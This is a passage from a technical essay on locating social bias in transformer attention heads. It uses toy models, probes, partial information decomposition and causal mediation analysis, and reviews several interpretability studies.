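The next three models also produce a gap between two groups, but the heads contribute to it in different ways. In all three, $g$ is 1 for the favoured group and 0 for the other, every head carries $g$, and the gap is 1. The first two models use functions from a toy transformer that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* to test automated searches for a network's important connections.

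In the first model, both heads copy the group, so $a = b = g$, and the MLP saturates:

$$m = \min(1,\ a + b) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

A probe on either head is perfectly accurate. Setting one head to zero changes nothing, because the other still brings the sum up to 1. The effects of removing each head separately therefore sum to 0, but removing both heads removes the whole gap. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares such cases to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that it is a problem for every theory that identifies causes through interventions.

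The two-head model is also a problem for automated searches. Chen and colleagues ran a greedy search that removed unimportant connections one by one. It kept only one of the two heads, and which one depended on the order of the search. A method that estimates effects from gradients kept neither, because the function is flat once the sum exceeds 1 and a small change to either head has no effect.

In the second model, both heads again copy the group, but the MLP needs both of them:

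$$m = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

A probe on either head is perfectly accurate, and setting either head to zero removes the whole gap, so the separate effects add up to twice the gap. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of this structure. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds only to both words together predicts "Prize". Corrupting either word stops the prediction, but putting back only one of them in a text of random words doesn't restore it.

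The third model has twelve heads and no MLP. Each head adds $g/12$ directly to the coordinate that the classifier reads. Each head has a direct contribution of 1/12, ablating it removes 1/12 of the gap, and the effects sum to 1.

| Model | Total gap | Probe on one head | Direct contribution of one head | Gap removed by ablating one head | Sum of separate effects | Equal split per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
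| Product of two signals | 2 | Chance | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Two copies, either is enough | 1 | Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two copies, both needed | 1 | Perfect | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Twelve small contributions | 1 | Perfect | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 | 1/12 |

The total gap is larger in the first model only because its scores run from −1 to +1, so the other numbers are better compared as fractions of the gap. Even as fractions, no single column distinguishes all four models. Ablating one head removes the whole gap both in the product model and in the model that needs both copies, and only the probe distinguishes these two. The probe can't distinguish between the models in which the heads carry the group.

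Probe results would also be less clear-cut in a real network. Suppose each of the twelve heads has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1/6. The best threshold on one head would classify only 60% of applicants correctly, compared with 81% for the sum of all twelve. With little data, 60% could easily be mistaken for chance. In the product model, the accuracy on one head is exactly 50%, and more data would not raise it.

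The ablation results also depend on replacing a head's output with zero. In the models with two copies, a head outputs zero for the disfavoured group and 0.5 on average. If the average is used instead, ablating one head when either copy is enough leaves scores of $\min(1,\ 1.5) = 1$ for the favoured group and $\min(1,\ 0.5) = 0.5$ for the disfavoured group. When both copies are needed, the scores are $\text{ReLU}(0.5) = 0.5$ and $\text{ReLU}(-0.5) = 0$. The gap is one half in both models, so each head appears to account for half of the bias, as it would if the heads simply added up. Using the average therefore hides the difference between redundancy and dependence here, although it is often the safer choice in a large network.

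The table has no row for a faulty measurement because these methods can't detect one. If the heads were responding to an incidental difference in wording between the two groups' applications, every entry in the table would stay the same. Only a control on the inputs, such as a comparison with paraphrases, can show that the gap is unrelated to the groups.

It is less certain how common each structure is in trained models. Chen and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They searched once for connections whose removal damaged the answer and again for connections whose restoration repaired it. They classified a connection as "both needed" if only the first search found it, as a duplicate if only the second did, and as additive if both did.

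Removing two "both needed" connections into the same component did about as much damage as removing one, as the toy model predicts. Removing one duplicate did little damage, but this is weaker evidence because it follows almost directly from how the duplicates were selected. The additive connections contributed most to the output. Mueller likewise expected that several causes of the same effect would usually add up, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet found strict overdetermination in a large language model. Interactions therefore sometimes occur, but anyone searching for a bias should not assume that they dominate.

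### The argument in general form

The two-head model supports a general argument with three premises:

1. A bias is a property of a model's input-output function.
2. A component's score summarizes how that function behaves under a chosen intervention.
3. The function need not be a sum of separate contributions from the components.

It follows that a model can have a real bias without having a locus among those components.

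The first premise follows from defining bias as a difference in output. Suppose another model gives the same scores to the same applicants, but computes the product in an early layer and carries it to the classifier through a single later head. The two models have the same bias, although only in the second is it located in a head. So we can't infer from a model's bias that one of its heads contains it.

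Some researchers use "bias" more broadly, to include associations inside a model. Guilbeault and colleagues found that the more strongly GPT-2 Large associates a social category with men, the older it tends to represent that category as being, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories. Such an association is a property of the representations, and the argument doesn't apply to it. It may or may not affect a particular output.

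The second premise covers ablation and patching most directly. The difference between zero and average ablation has already shown how much a score can depend on the replacement value. It can depend just as much on the inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the chosen set of prompts, and the two-head model gives a simple example. If a researcher tests only older applicants, $b$ is always +1 and the score is just $a$. The first head then passes all three conditions and is the locus of a bias against older women. Among younger applicants it is the locus of a bias against men. Both findings are correct, but someone who ran only one of these tests would not discover that the second head decides which group the first one harms. (Probes and direct attribution involve no intervention on the network, but they summarize even less of its behaviour, since they ignore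 what later layers do with a head's output.)

For the third premise, suppose that the score were a sum $f_1(a) + f_2(b)$, where the two functions could be anything at all. Then

$$F(+,+) - F(+,-) - F(-,+) + F(-,-) = 0,$$

because each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In the two-head model the left side is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. No assignment of separate contributions to the heads can therefore reproduce the scores, however cleverly we choose it.

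The two-head model shows only that a bias need not have a locus. Neither head meets the conditions for one, although the gap is as large as the model's scores allow. A slightly non-additive function may still depend almost entirely on one head. Additivity doesn't guarantee a locus either, as the twelve-head model shows.

### Whether the MLP or the classifier is the locus

The MLP in the two-head model meets all three conditions for being a locus of the bias. Its output identifies the applicant's group perfectly, setting that output to zero gives every applicant the same score, and replacing it with the output from an applicant in the other group changes the score by 2. The conclusion for this model therefore applies only to its heads.

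However, the MLP passes because everything that affects the score has to go through it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that when we patch in a component's value from another run, that value already reflects everything the earlier components did in that run. The MLP's output therefore includes the effects of both heads. By the same reasoning, every bias in every model would be located in the input to the final classifier, which would be true but would not explain how any of them arises.

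The MLP only checks whether two signals agree, so its weights don't refer to gender or age either. If the first head detected whether a sentence's subject was plural and the second whether its verb was, the same MLP would favor sentences whose subject and verb agree. The bias requires both the heads' signals and the way the MLP combines them. To repair the model, one could retrain either head to ignore its attribute, which would remove the bias without any change to the MLP.

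### Whether a fair split is enough

Another reply is that we can always divide a joint effect fairly. The Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing what a group achieves together, assigns each head a number, and the numbers sum to the whole gap. In the two-head model, each head gets 1. Any rule that treats the heads alike would give the same answer because their roles are symmetrical.

A fair split of the gap between the heads exists for every model, but an engineer can't use it to predict what removing a head would do. In both models with two copies, each head also receives half of the gap. Removing one head changes nothing if either copy is enough, and removes the entire bias if both are needed. If the heads' effects simply added up, removing one would remove half of the bias. A fair split also doesn't locate the bias in either head, because it gives neither the whole gap.

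### Whether better units restore a locus

The most far-reaching reply is that heads are the wrong units. The two-head model largely supports this, because the same bias looks different at each level of description. It is a pure interaction between the heads, but it splits evenly between the two neurons in the MLP, and it sits in a single unit when the MLP is treated as a whole. Removing the first neuron lowers the score of older men from +1 to −1, which lowers the favoured group's average from 1 to 0 and shrinks the gap from 2 to 1. Removing the second neuron instead also shrinks the gap by 1, so the two effects add up to the full gap of 2.

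The bias can even be located before the MLP, in a single direction in the residual stream, $u = a + b$, which combines the outputs of both heads and belongs to neither. Its value is +2 or −2 for favoured applicants and 0 for disfavoured ones. Testing whether $u$ is far from zero identifies the group perfectly, although a linear probe cannot. Setting $u$ to zero gives every applicant a score of −1, and copying $u$ from an applicant in the other group changes the score by 2. This direction therefore meets all three conditions.

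Whether a bias has a locus therefore depends on the units we choose. In the same network, it can be true that no single head is the locus of the bias and that one direction across two heads is. A report that calls a bias localized or distributed is incomplete unless it names the units.

But finding a locus is trivial if we may choose any units we like. We could describe the two heads by the pair $(ab,\ b)$ instead of $(a,\ b)$ without losing information, because multiplying the two new values gives back $a$. The first new unit is the group itself, and it passes all three conditions before the MLP runs. It passes only because the new description already includes the multiplication that the MLP was supposed to perform.

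Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They consider maps that translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, so that changing a variable should have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments, nonlinear maps perfectly matched randomly initialized language models to an algorithm for the task with Mary and John, although these models could not do the task.

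The proof doesn't extend to linear maps, so the same criticism doesn't apply to a direction such as $u$. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, which suggests that its complexity reflects what a model has learned. Locating a bias in newly chosen units is therefore evidence about the network only if the units are simple enough that the search could have failed.

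## What a linear probe on one head can miss

No probe on a single head of the two-head model could find the disfavoured group. In a trained model, a probe that does no better than chance is harder to interpret, because the head may encode nothing about the attribute, only part of a combination spread across heads, or the whole attribute in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

### What the probe measures

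Let $G$ be the attribute and $z_h$ a head's output at a chosen position. For an attribute with two values, a linear probe computes

$$q(G = 1 \mid z_h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z_h + c)}},$$

and training chooses $w$ and $c$ to minimize the average of $-\log_2 q(G \mid z_h)$, the probe's loss. Before seeing the head's output, we have $H(G)$ bits of uncertainty about the attribute, which is one bit if both values are equally common. The information that the probe extracts is the reduction in that uncertainty on new data:

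$$I_{\text{lin}}(G; z_h) = H(G) - \text{average loss}.$$

This can't exceed the mutual information $I(G; z_h)$, which is what the best possible classifier could extract from the same head. That in turn can't exceed the information in all the heads together:

$$I_{\text{lin}}(G; z_h) \;\le\; I(G; z_h) \;\le\; I(G; z_1, \dots, z_H).$$

Each inequality corresponds to a way a probe can miss a real attribute. The second explains the miss in the two-head model, where either head alone gives zero bits of information about the group but both together give one bit.

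Suppose instead that a single head attends to both the name and the graduation year and outputs the pair $(a, b)$. Its output determines the group completely, so $I(G; z_h)$ is one bit, but the best linear probe still has both weights at zero and extracts nothing. The first inequality accounts for this gap, and a classifier that could multiply $a$ by $b$ would recover the group.

It makes sense to start with linear probes because the model's own classifier and the first step of each MLP neuron are both linear. A linear probe therefore estimates what a single later unit could get directly from the head, but not what a whole MLP could compute from it.

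### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information alone doesn't show how information is distributed across two heads. Williams and Beer proposed a more detailed breakdown, called partial information decomposition, in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) give the example of two letters in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. The information is synergistic if one letter is encrypted and the other contains the instructions for decrypting it, because neither conveys the message alone. It is redundant if both letters contain the same plain text.

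For two heads, the decomposition divides the information about $G$ into four parts: redundant information $R$, which either head supplies, unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$, which only one of them supplies, and synergy $S$, which requires both. The parts must satisfy

$$I(G; z_1) = R + U_1, \qquad I(G; z_2) = R + U_2,$$

$$I(G; z_1, z_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

For the product of two independent, evenly split bits, the left-hand sides are 0, 0 and 1. If no part can be negative, the first two equations imply that $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are zero. The third then gives $S = 1$, so the entire bit is synergy.

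| Case | $I(G; z_1)$ | $I(G; z_2)$ | Joint | $R$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, even mix | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product, 70% younger applicants | 0.12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Two copies of the group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row uses the same network as the first but different applicants. Most of these applicants are young, so a man is 70% likely to be in the disfavoured group, and a probe on the first head now partly works. Synergy depends on both the heads and the data, so a researcher can change it by choosing different test inputs.

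The third row applies whether the MLP needs both copies or only one, because the decomposition describes only the statistics of the heads' outputs, not what later layers do with them. Liardi and colleagues note more generally that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, in which case no purely statistical measure can distinguish them. So finding redundancy doesn't guarantee that removing one head is harmless.

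An older and simpler measure, co-information, adds the information each source gives separately and subtracts what they give together. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) notes that this equals redundancy minus synergy, so the two can cancel. They do in a toy example from *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026). One source carries two of three random bits openly and the third in encrypted form. The other carries the second bit and the key to the third. The sources give 2 bits and 1 bit separately and 3 bits together, so co-information is zero despite one bit of redundancy (the second bit) and one bit of synergy (the third).

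### Why the parts are disputed and hard to compute

With two sources, there are three equations and four unknowns, so one of the parts has to be defined separately, and most researchers define redundancy. Williams and Beer measure how much each source reveals about each value of the target, take the smaller of the two amounts, and average it over all the values. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that this definition does not fully capture what redundancy means.

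In the standard counterexample, the sources are two independent bits and the target is the pair of them. Each source reveals one bit, and together they reveal two. Under the original definition, redundancy is the smaller of the two individual amounts, here one bit, which leaves one bit of synergy. The equations also allow each source to supply one unique bit, with no redundancy or synergy, which seems more natural because the sources have nothing in common.

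Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus. A better definition can't resolve all of the disagreement. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that the parts can't keep all three of these properties of ordinary information: they are never negative, relabelling outcomes doesn't change them, and information about two targets equals information about the first plus information about the second given the first. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, had already shown that one prominent definition for two sources can't be extended to a full decomposition for three or more without making some parts negative.

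For the evenly split product, every definition with non-negative parts gives one bit of synergy. The choice of definition does matter in trained models, where heads usually carry some information of each type.

A separate problem is that the number of parts grows much faster than the number of equations. With three heads, one part is the information available from either the first head or the second and third together, and every other such combination has its own part. According to Matthias and colleagues, the number of parts for $n$ sources is the $n$th Dedekind number minus two, while mutual information gives only $2^n - 1$ equations. Three heads give 18 parts and 7 equations, and six heads give 7,828,352 parts and 63 equations. Eight heads, the number in one layer of the original transformer, give more than $10^{22}$ parts.

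Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call the full calculation intractable for six or more variables. They list four alternatives: calculating only selected parts, using a reduced decomposition, analysing small subsets of the sources, or summarising the net balance between redundancy and synergy. Analysing pairs is the most common choice for attention heads, but it can't detect information that requires three heads at once. The number of combinations grows similarly for interaction indices, which measure effects on the output instead of information.

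### An attribute that becomes readable after the MLPs

In a series of posts from December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model could correctly identify. A single name token is usually not enough to identify the sport, so the model has to combine tokens such as "Michael" and "Jordan", and the sport becomes linearly readable only later.

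Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 first combine the parts of an athlete's name at its last token. For two-token names, the result is approximately the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn this sum into a representation from which a linear classifier can read the athlete's sport. The classifier's accuracy reaches about 90% by layer 6 and levels off around layer 8. Averaging out all attention from layer 2 onwards did little damage to this process, but removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 severely damaged it.

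A linear classifier has trouble with the sum because its scores must add up. If $s$ is a linear score for "basketball", then

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan}).$$

If the structure is linear, the scores of the two real basketball players add up to the same total as the scores of the two mixed names, so if both real players score above zero, at least one mixed name must as well. A Google DeepMind follow-up measured how far each layer departs from this equality. The outputs of most MLPs were 60% to 70% of the way to having no such linear structure.

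In this example, a probe can miss the sport in two ways, depending on where the researcher looks. Before the heads combine the first name and surname, most of the information about the sport exists only in the two names jointly. Afterward, that information is in one vector, but in a nonlinear form. A probe for the sport on one of the early heads would find little, although the model can't do the task without those heads. A probe on head 20 of layer 16 would do very well, because that head moves the finished answer to the end of the prompt.

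The separation isn't perfect. Some surnames already hint at a sport, and probe accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the MLPs, with a marked jump between layers 4 and 5. No single neuron combined the two names in one step. The researchers took the neurons that feed the layer-16 head and measured how far each one's response to a full name exceeded what adding the separate effects of the first name and surname would predict. For the median neuron, only about 23% of this excess came from its own nonlinearity, and the rest came from earlier MLPs. The researchers thought they had mostly failed to explain the lookup neuron by neuron.

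Later work has found both more and less localized mechanisms. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single MLP neurons tied to one person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the sign of one such neuron cut the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama to 12% of its normal level but left recall of facts about Donald Trump almost unchanged. They found similarly selective effects for 131 of 200 people and places, but the evidence was weaker in the six other models they tested.

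*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) instead examines which layers have to process a name before the model can retrieve a particular fact. In two 8-billion-parameter models, retrieval usually required several layers, often with gaps between them. In about 80% of cases a different set of layers also worked, although it isn't clear that the model uses these alternatives in normal operation. The two findings are compatible, since one neuron could help to identify a person while several layers retrieve a fact about them.

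Not every fact needs an MLP to be readable. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a linear map could read each attribute almost perfectly from the subject's embedding when the embeddings were trained, and the MLP learned to select the queried attribute. The same readout did no better than chance when the embeddings were random and fixed. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructs MLPs that store given facts, so the location of each fact is known in advance and no reverse-engineering is needed.

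### Two studies of synergy between heads

Two studies from 2026 measured how attention heads share information, but neither measured synergy about a social attribute, such as gender or age, or about a biased output.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by how synergistic their pairings with other heads are compared with how redundant they are. They had Gemma, Llama and Qwen models generate 100-token answers to prompts in six categories, from grammar correction to abstract reasoning, and recorded the length of every head's output vector at each token. For each pair of heads, they then decomposed the information that the two lengths at one token carry about the two lengths at the next, and kept the synergy and redundancy that persisted over time.

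Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, while heads in early and late layers ranked as more redundant. The same pattern appeared in the expert modules of a DeepSeek model. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

Ablating heads in order of synergy changed the models' output distributions more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on a math benchmark more than adding noise to random or redundant heads. Over five runs on a small Qwen model, reinforcement learning produced gains about 1.4 standard deviations larger when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated a random half. Supervised training showed no such difference.

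These results show that the ranking identifies heads that matter for performance. They are weaker evidence that synergy is the reason, because the most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random sets came from the whole model. Comparing heads within the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of layer position.

The length of a head's output vector also leaves out most of the information the head carries, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-head model, every head output is +1 or −1, which has length 1, so this method would find no information in either head and no synergy between them.

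Another difficulty is that the study decomposes information about the heads' own next values, whereas Riedl and Rosas define emergence by synergy about outcomes relevant to the task. Definitions of redundancy also disagree most clearly when the target is a pair of future values. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say they used Williams and Beer's original definition in the study, but Riedl and Rosas say it used a different one, which takes the smaller of the two mutual informations. Under both definitions, the independent sources in the two-bit counterexample have one bit of redundancy.

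Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, treats heads as players that each minimize a quantity called free energy. After several simplifying assumptions, the free energy of a set of heads reduces to the joint entropy of their outputs, with each output replaced by the positions that received the most attention. The three-way term for a set of heads is then

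$$H_{12} + H_{13} + H_{23} - H_1 - H_2 - H_3 - H_{123}.$$

Using 500 mathematics problems, Bouchaffra found that this term was negative for every triple of heads examined in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama, a small open model. The analysis of BERT and GPT-2 covered only the first layer. One triple in GPT-2 had a value of −5.403. Bouchaffra interprets the negative values as redundancy among the heads in each triple.

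A simpler explanation is the sample size. Suppose each head's sequence of most-attended positions never repeats across the 500 problems. The estimated entropy of any head, pair or triple is then $\ln 500 = 6.215$, the maximum for 500 examples. The mutual information of every pair comes out as 6.215 and every three-way term as −6.215, even if the heads are unrelated.

Nearly all the pairs in BERT have a reported value of 6.215. The GPT-2 triple fits this pattern because it includes a head with lower entropy, and the pairs containing that head have values of about 5.4. The negative terms are therefore weak evidence of redundancy, and even strong evidence of redundancy would not rule out synergy about a particular attribute.

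Bouchaffra also used the entropies to decide which heads to remove from GPT-2. Removing 20% of them raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. The score used to select the heads included only single-head and pairwise terms, so this result doesn't test the three-way terms.

### When the model may not use what a probe can read

A probe can also succeed without showing that the head encodes the attribute. One reason is that the probe may have learned the attribute during its own training. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for gender on biographies in which the same first names recur. A head that carries only the identity of the name would be enough, because the probe can memorize the label for each name, such as "Mary" or "John". Testing on new biographies wouldn't reveal this if they contain the same names.

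John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this kind of memorization. A researcher gives each word a random label, keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, and trains a second probe of the same design to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, the second probe can succeed only by memorizing them. The first probe's accuracy on the real attribute is informative to the extent that it exceeds the second probe's accuracy on the random labels. In the example above, each first name would get a random label. Testing on names absent from the probe's training data would be a further check.

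A probe that passes this test shows that the attribute is in the head, but not that the model uses it. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, and *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that even several interventions can leave a head's role uncertain.

Quirke studied arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For most combinations of model and task, Quirke found up to five heads whose ablation damaged performance on that task much more than on the other tasks. Simple linear probes on these heads' combined outputs classified the type of task in the prompt with 76% to 93% accuracy. Restoring a head's original output often repaired most of the damage from ablating it.

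The last test was whether a head's output could carry an operation into a different prompt. In Qwen's clock-time problems, Quirke took the output of a first-layer head from an addition prompt and inserted it into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209, but inserting the head's output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head had carried over something general about the prompt, and there was no sign that it had carried the operation.

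None of the tested heads transferred an operation cleanly. But Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and doesn't conclude that transferable states are absent. When the prompt left the task unclear, the same kind of intervention with a known task representation raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but that representation could not override an explicit instruction.

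A study of bias would need a similar control. Moving a head's output from a woman's biography into a man's might lower the score for "professor", but moving it from another man's biography might lower the score too. Only the difference between the two effects could be due to gender.

### Better probes and their risks

The simplest improvement is to train a linear probe on the concatenated outputs of several heads. This helps when each head carries a weak version of the attribute, as in the noisy twelve-head model, but not when the attribute is a product of two signals.

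Concatenation also makes overfitting easier. A linear classifier with $d$ inputs can fit any labelling of $d + 1$ examples, unless the examples all lie on one hyperplane. One GPT-2 head has 64 outputs, so a probe on it can fit any labelling of 65 examples. A probe on all twelve heads of a layer can do the same for 769. In the study of athletes, the residual stream had 2,560 dimensions and there were about 1,500 athletes, so a probe could have fitted randomly assigned sports perfectly. The researchers tested on held-out athletes and repeated this with ten splits because the results were noisy.

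Searching through many heads can also make an uninformative head look informative, even on held-out data. Suppose all 144 heads of GPT-2 small carry nothing about an attribute, and a researcher tests a probe on each with the same 200 people. If the errors are independent, the best head will score about 59% on average. That is close to the 60% for a head in the noisy twelve-head model, which does carry a twelfth of the bias. The risk is greater with pairs of heads, since there are 10,296 of them. A researcher who picks the best head or pair needs a fresh set of people to measure its accuracy. Google DeepMind's researchers also recommend building probes from the model's own weights where possible. Their probe combined the layer-16 head with the final classifier, needed no training on the athletes, and kept 98% accuracy.

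Nonlinear probes can detect products, and comparing their results across heads can show why a linear probe on one head missed an attribute. If a nonlinear probe succeeds on a head where a linear probe fails, that head encodes the attribute nonlinearly. If nonlinear probes fail on each head alone but succeed on two heads together, the information is at least partly joint. This second conclusion is reliable only if the single-head probes are as flexible as the two-head probe and have enough data.

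A probe that uses every product of one output from each of two 64-dimensional heads has 4,096 weights, far more than a linear probe, so control tasks are more important here. A nonlinear probe may also combine features that the model itself never combines. If the probe finds gender in one head and age in another and multiplies them, this shows only that a later layer could do the same.

Nonlinear probes can also fail to recover information a model has learned. An athlete's full name determines the sport, so the activations contain enough information to identify it once the early heads have combined the name's tokens. But no general rule maps names to sports. A nonlinear probe could memorize the athletes in its training data and still do poorly on new ones, because the associations between names and sports are stored in the MLP weights.

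Comparing linear probes before and after an MLP uses the model's own computation instead. An MLP can't add information about the attribute that its input lacks, but it can make existing information linearly readable, as it does for the group in the two-head model. Higher accuracy after the MLP suggests that the model has combined signals, but the MLP may just have amplified a weak signal that was already readable. The researchers thought that Pythia's MLPs after layer 6 mostly amplified such signals.

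The probes being compared should have the same number of inputs, because an MLP's hidden layer is wider than the residual stream and a probe there can overfit more easily. A wide hidden layer with random weights can also make a product of two signals readable by a linear probe. Repeating the comparison with the MLP's weights randomized would show how much of the rise in probe accuracy comes from what the model learned.

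## Interaction terms in ablation and patching

Unlike a probe, patching shows how later layers use a head's output, but the result depends on the state of the rest of the network. In the two-head model, for example, replacing the first head's output for a man with its output for a woman can raise or lower the score, depending on the applicant's age. Causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for tracing how a cause produces its effect, can separate the head's own effect from the effect that depends on the rest of the network.

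### Four runs of the model

Take one head and two inputs, which researchers usually call the clean input and the counterfactual input. The head's output can come from either input, and so can everything that reaches later layers without passing through the head. This gives four runs:

| | Rest of the model on the clean input | Rest of the model on the counterfactual input |
|---|---|---|
| Head's output from the clean input | $F_{11}$ | $F_{10}$ |
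| Head's output from the counterfactual input | $F_{01}$ | $F_{00}$ |

The first subscript refers to the head and the second to the rest of the model. The "rest" is the residual stream to which the head adds its output, including what the other heads in the same layer write. $F_{11}$ and $F_{00}$ come from ordinary runs, and the other two values require patching. Later layers run unpatched on the resulting mixture.

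The *pure indirect effect* is the change from inserting the head's clean output into a run that is otherwise counterfactual:

$$\text{PIE} = F_{10} - F_{00}.$$

The *natural indirect effect* is the loss from replacing the head's output in a run that is otherwise clean:

$$\text{NIE} = F_{11} - F_{01}.$$

The *interaction term* is the difference between the two:

$$\text{INT} = F_{11} - F_{10} - F_{01} + F_{00}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}.$$

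Patching a counterfactual output into a clean run therefore never measures the pure effect alone. It always returns the pure effect plus the interaction, and the sum doesn't show how much came from each. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* derives this result for activation patching and also splits the total effect of changing the input:

$$F_{11} - F_{00} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT},$$

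where the pure direct effect, $\text{PDE} = F_{01} - F_{00}$, is the change from making everything except the head clean.

In the two-head model, suppose the clean applicant is an older man and the counterfactual applicant is a younger woman. Both score +1, so the total effect is zero. The mixed runs represent a younger man and an older woman, who both score −1. For the first head, the pure effect is −1 − 1 = −2, the natural effect is 1 − (−1) = +2, and the interaction is +4. Depending on the direction of patching, a researcher would conclude that the head's clean output either lowers or raises the score.

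The direction matters especially in studies of bias, because neither the man's biography nor the woman's is the correct one, so the choice of which to call "clean" and which "counterfactual" is arbitrary. Swapping the labels exchanges the natural and pure effects and reverses their signs, but leaves the interaction term unchanged.

The names also vary between authors. The definitions above follow *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, but other work on mediation calls the pure effect the "natural indirect effect" and calls our natural effect the "total indirect effect". The 2020 mediation study of gender bias, covered in a later section, also reports natural indirect effects. When comparing results from different studies, checking which run the researchers patched is safer than relying on the name.

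### The interaction term as curvature

The interaction depends on how much the head's output changes, how much the rest changes, and how sharply the later layers bend in between. Let $\delta_h$ be the change in what the head writes to the residual stream between the two inputs, and $\delta_r$ the change in the rest of the stream at that point. Let $\Psi$ be the function that later layers compute from the stream to the output $F$. Then

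$$\text{INT} = \delta_h^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_r.$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is an average of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how much the effect of moving coordinate $i$ changes as coordinate $j$ moves.

To derive the formula, start from the counterfactual stream $z'$, add a fraction $s$ of the head's change and a fraction $t$ of the rest's change, and call the output

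$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_h + t\,\delta_r).$$

The four runs are the corners of this parallelogram. The natural effect is $g(1,1) - g(0,1)$, the change along one side, and the pure effect is $g(1,0) - g(0,0)$, the change along the opposite side. They differ only if the slope in $s$ changes as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Adding up those changes in slope gives

$$\text{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,dt\,ds,$$

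and the chain rule turns the integrand into $\delta_h^\top \nabla^2\Psi\,\delta_r$. The Hessian is averaged over the whole parallelogram because the curvature may differ from point to point.

If the two-head model multiplied $a$ by $b$ directly, the relevant second derivative would be 1 everywhere. Between an older man and a younger woman, each head's output changes by 2, so the interaction is 2 · 1 · 2 = 4, as before. The actual model uses ReLUs, which have no second derivative at their corners, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it. It does apply to transformers built from smooth functions such as GELU and softmax, which include most current language models. The formula also gives an upper bound:

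$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_h\rVert\,\lVert\delta_r\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert,$$

where the maximum is over the parallelogram and the last norm is the largest curvature in any direction.

Near-identical prompts can therefore hide interactions. If both changes shrink to a quarter of their size and the curvature stays about the same, a pure effect of 1 falls to roughly 0.25, but an interaction of 0.4 falls to 0.025. The interaction drops from 40% of the pure effect to 10% in the same network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found this in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. When the counterfactual swapped tokens for similar ones, the interactions largely disappeared and the two effects ranked the heads in nearly the same order. The interactions became large when the counterfactual replaced all the names so that none was repeated.

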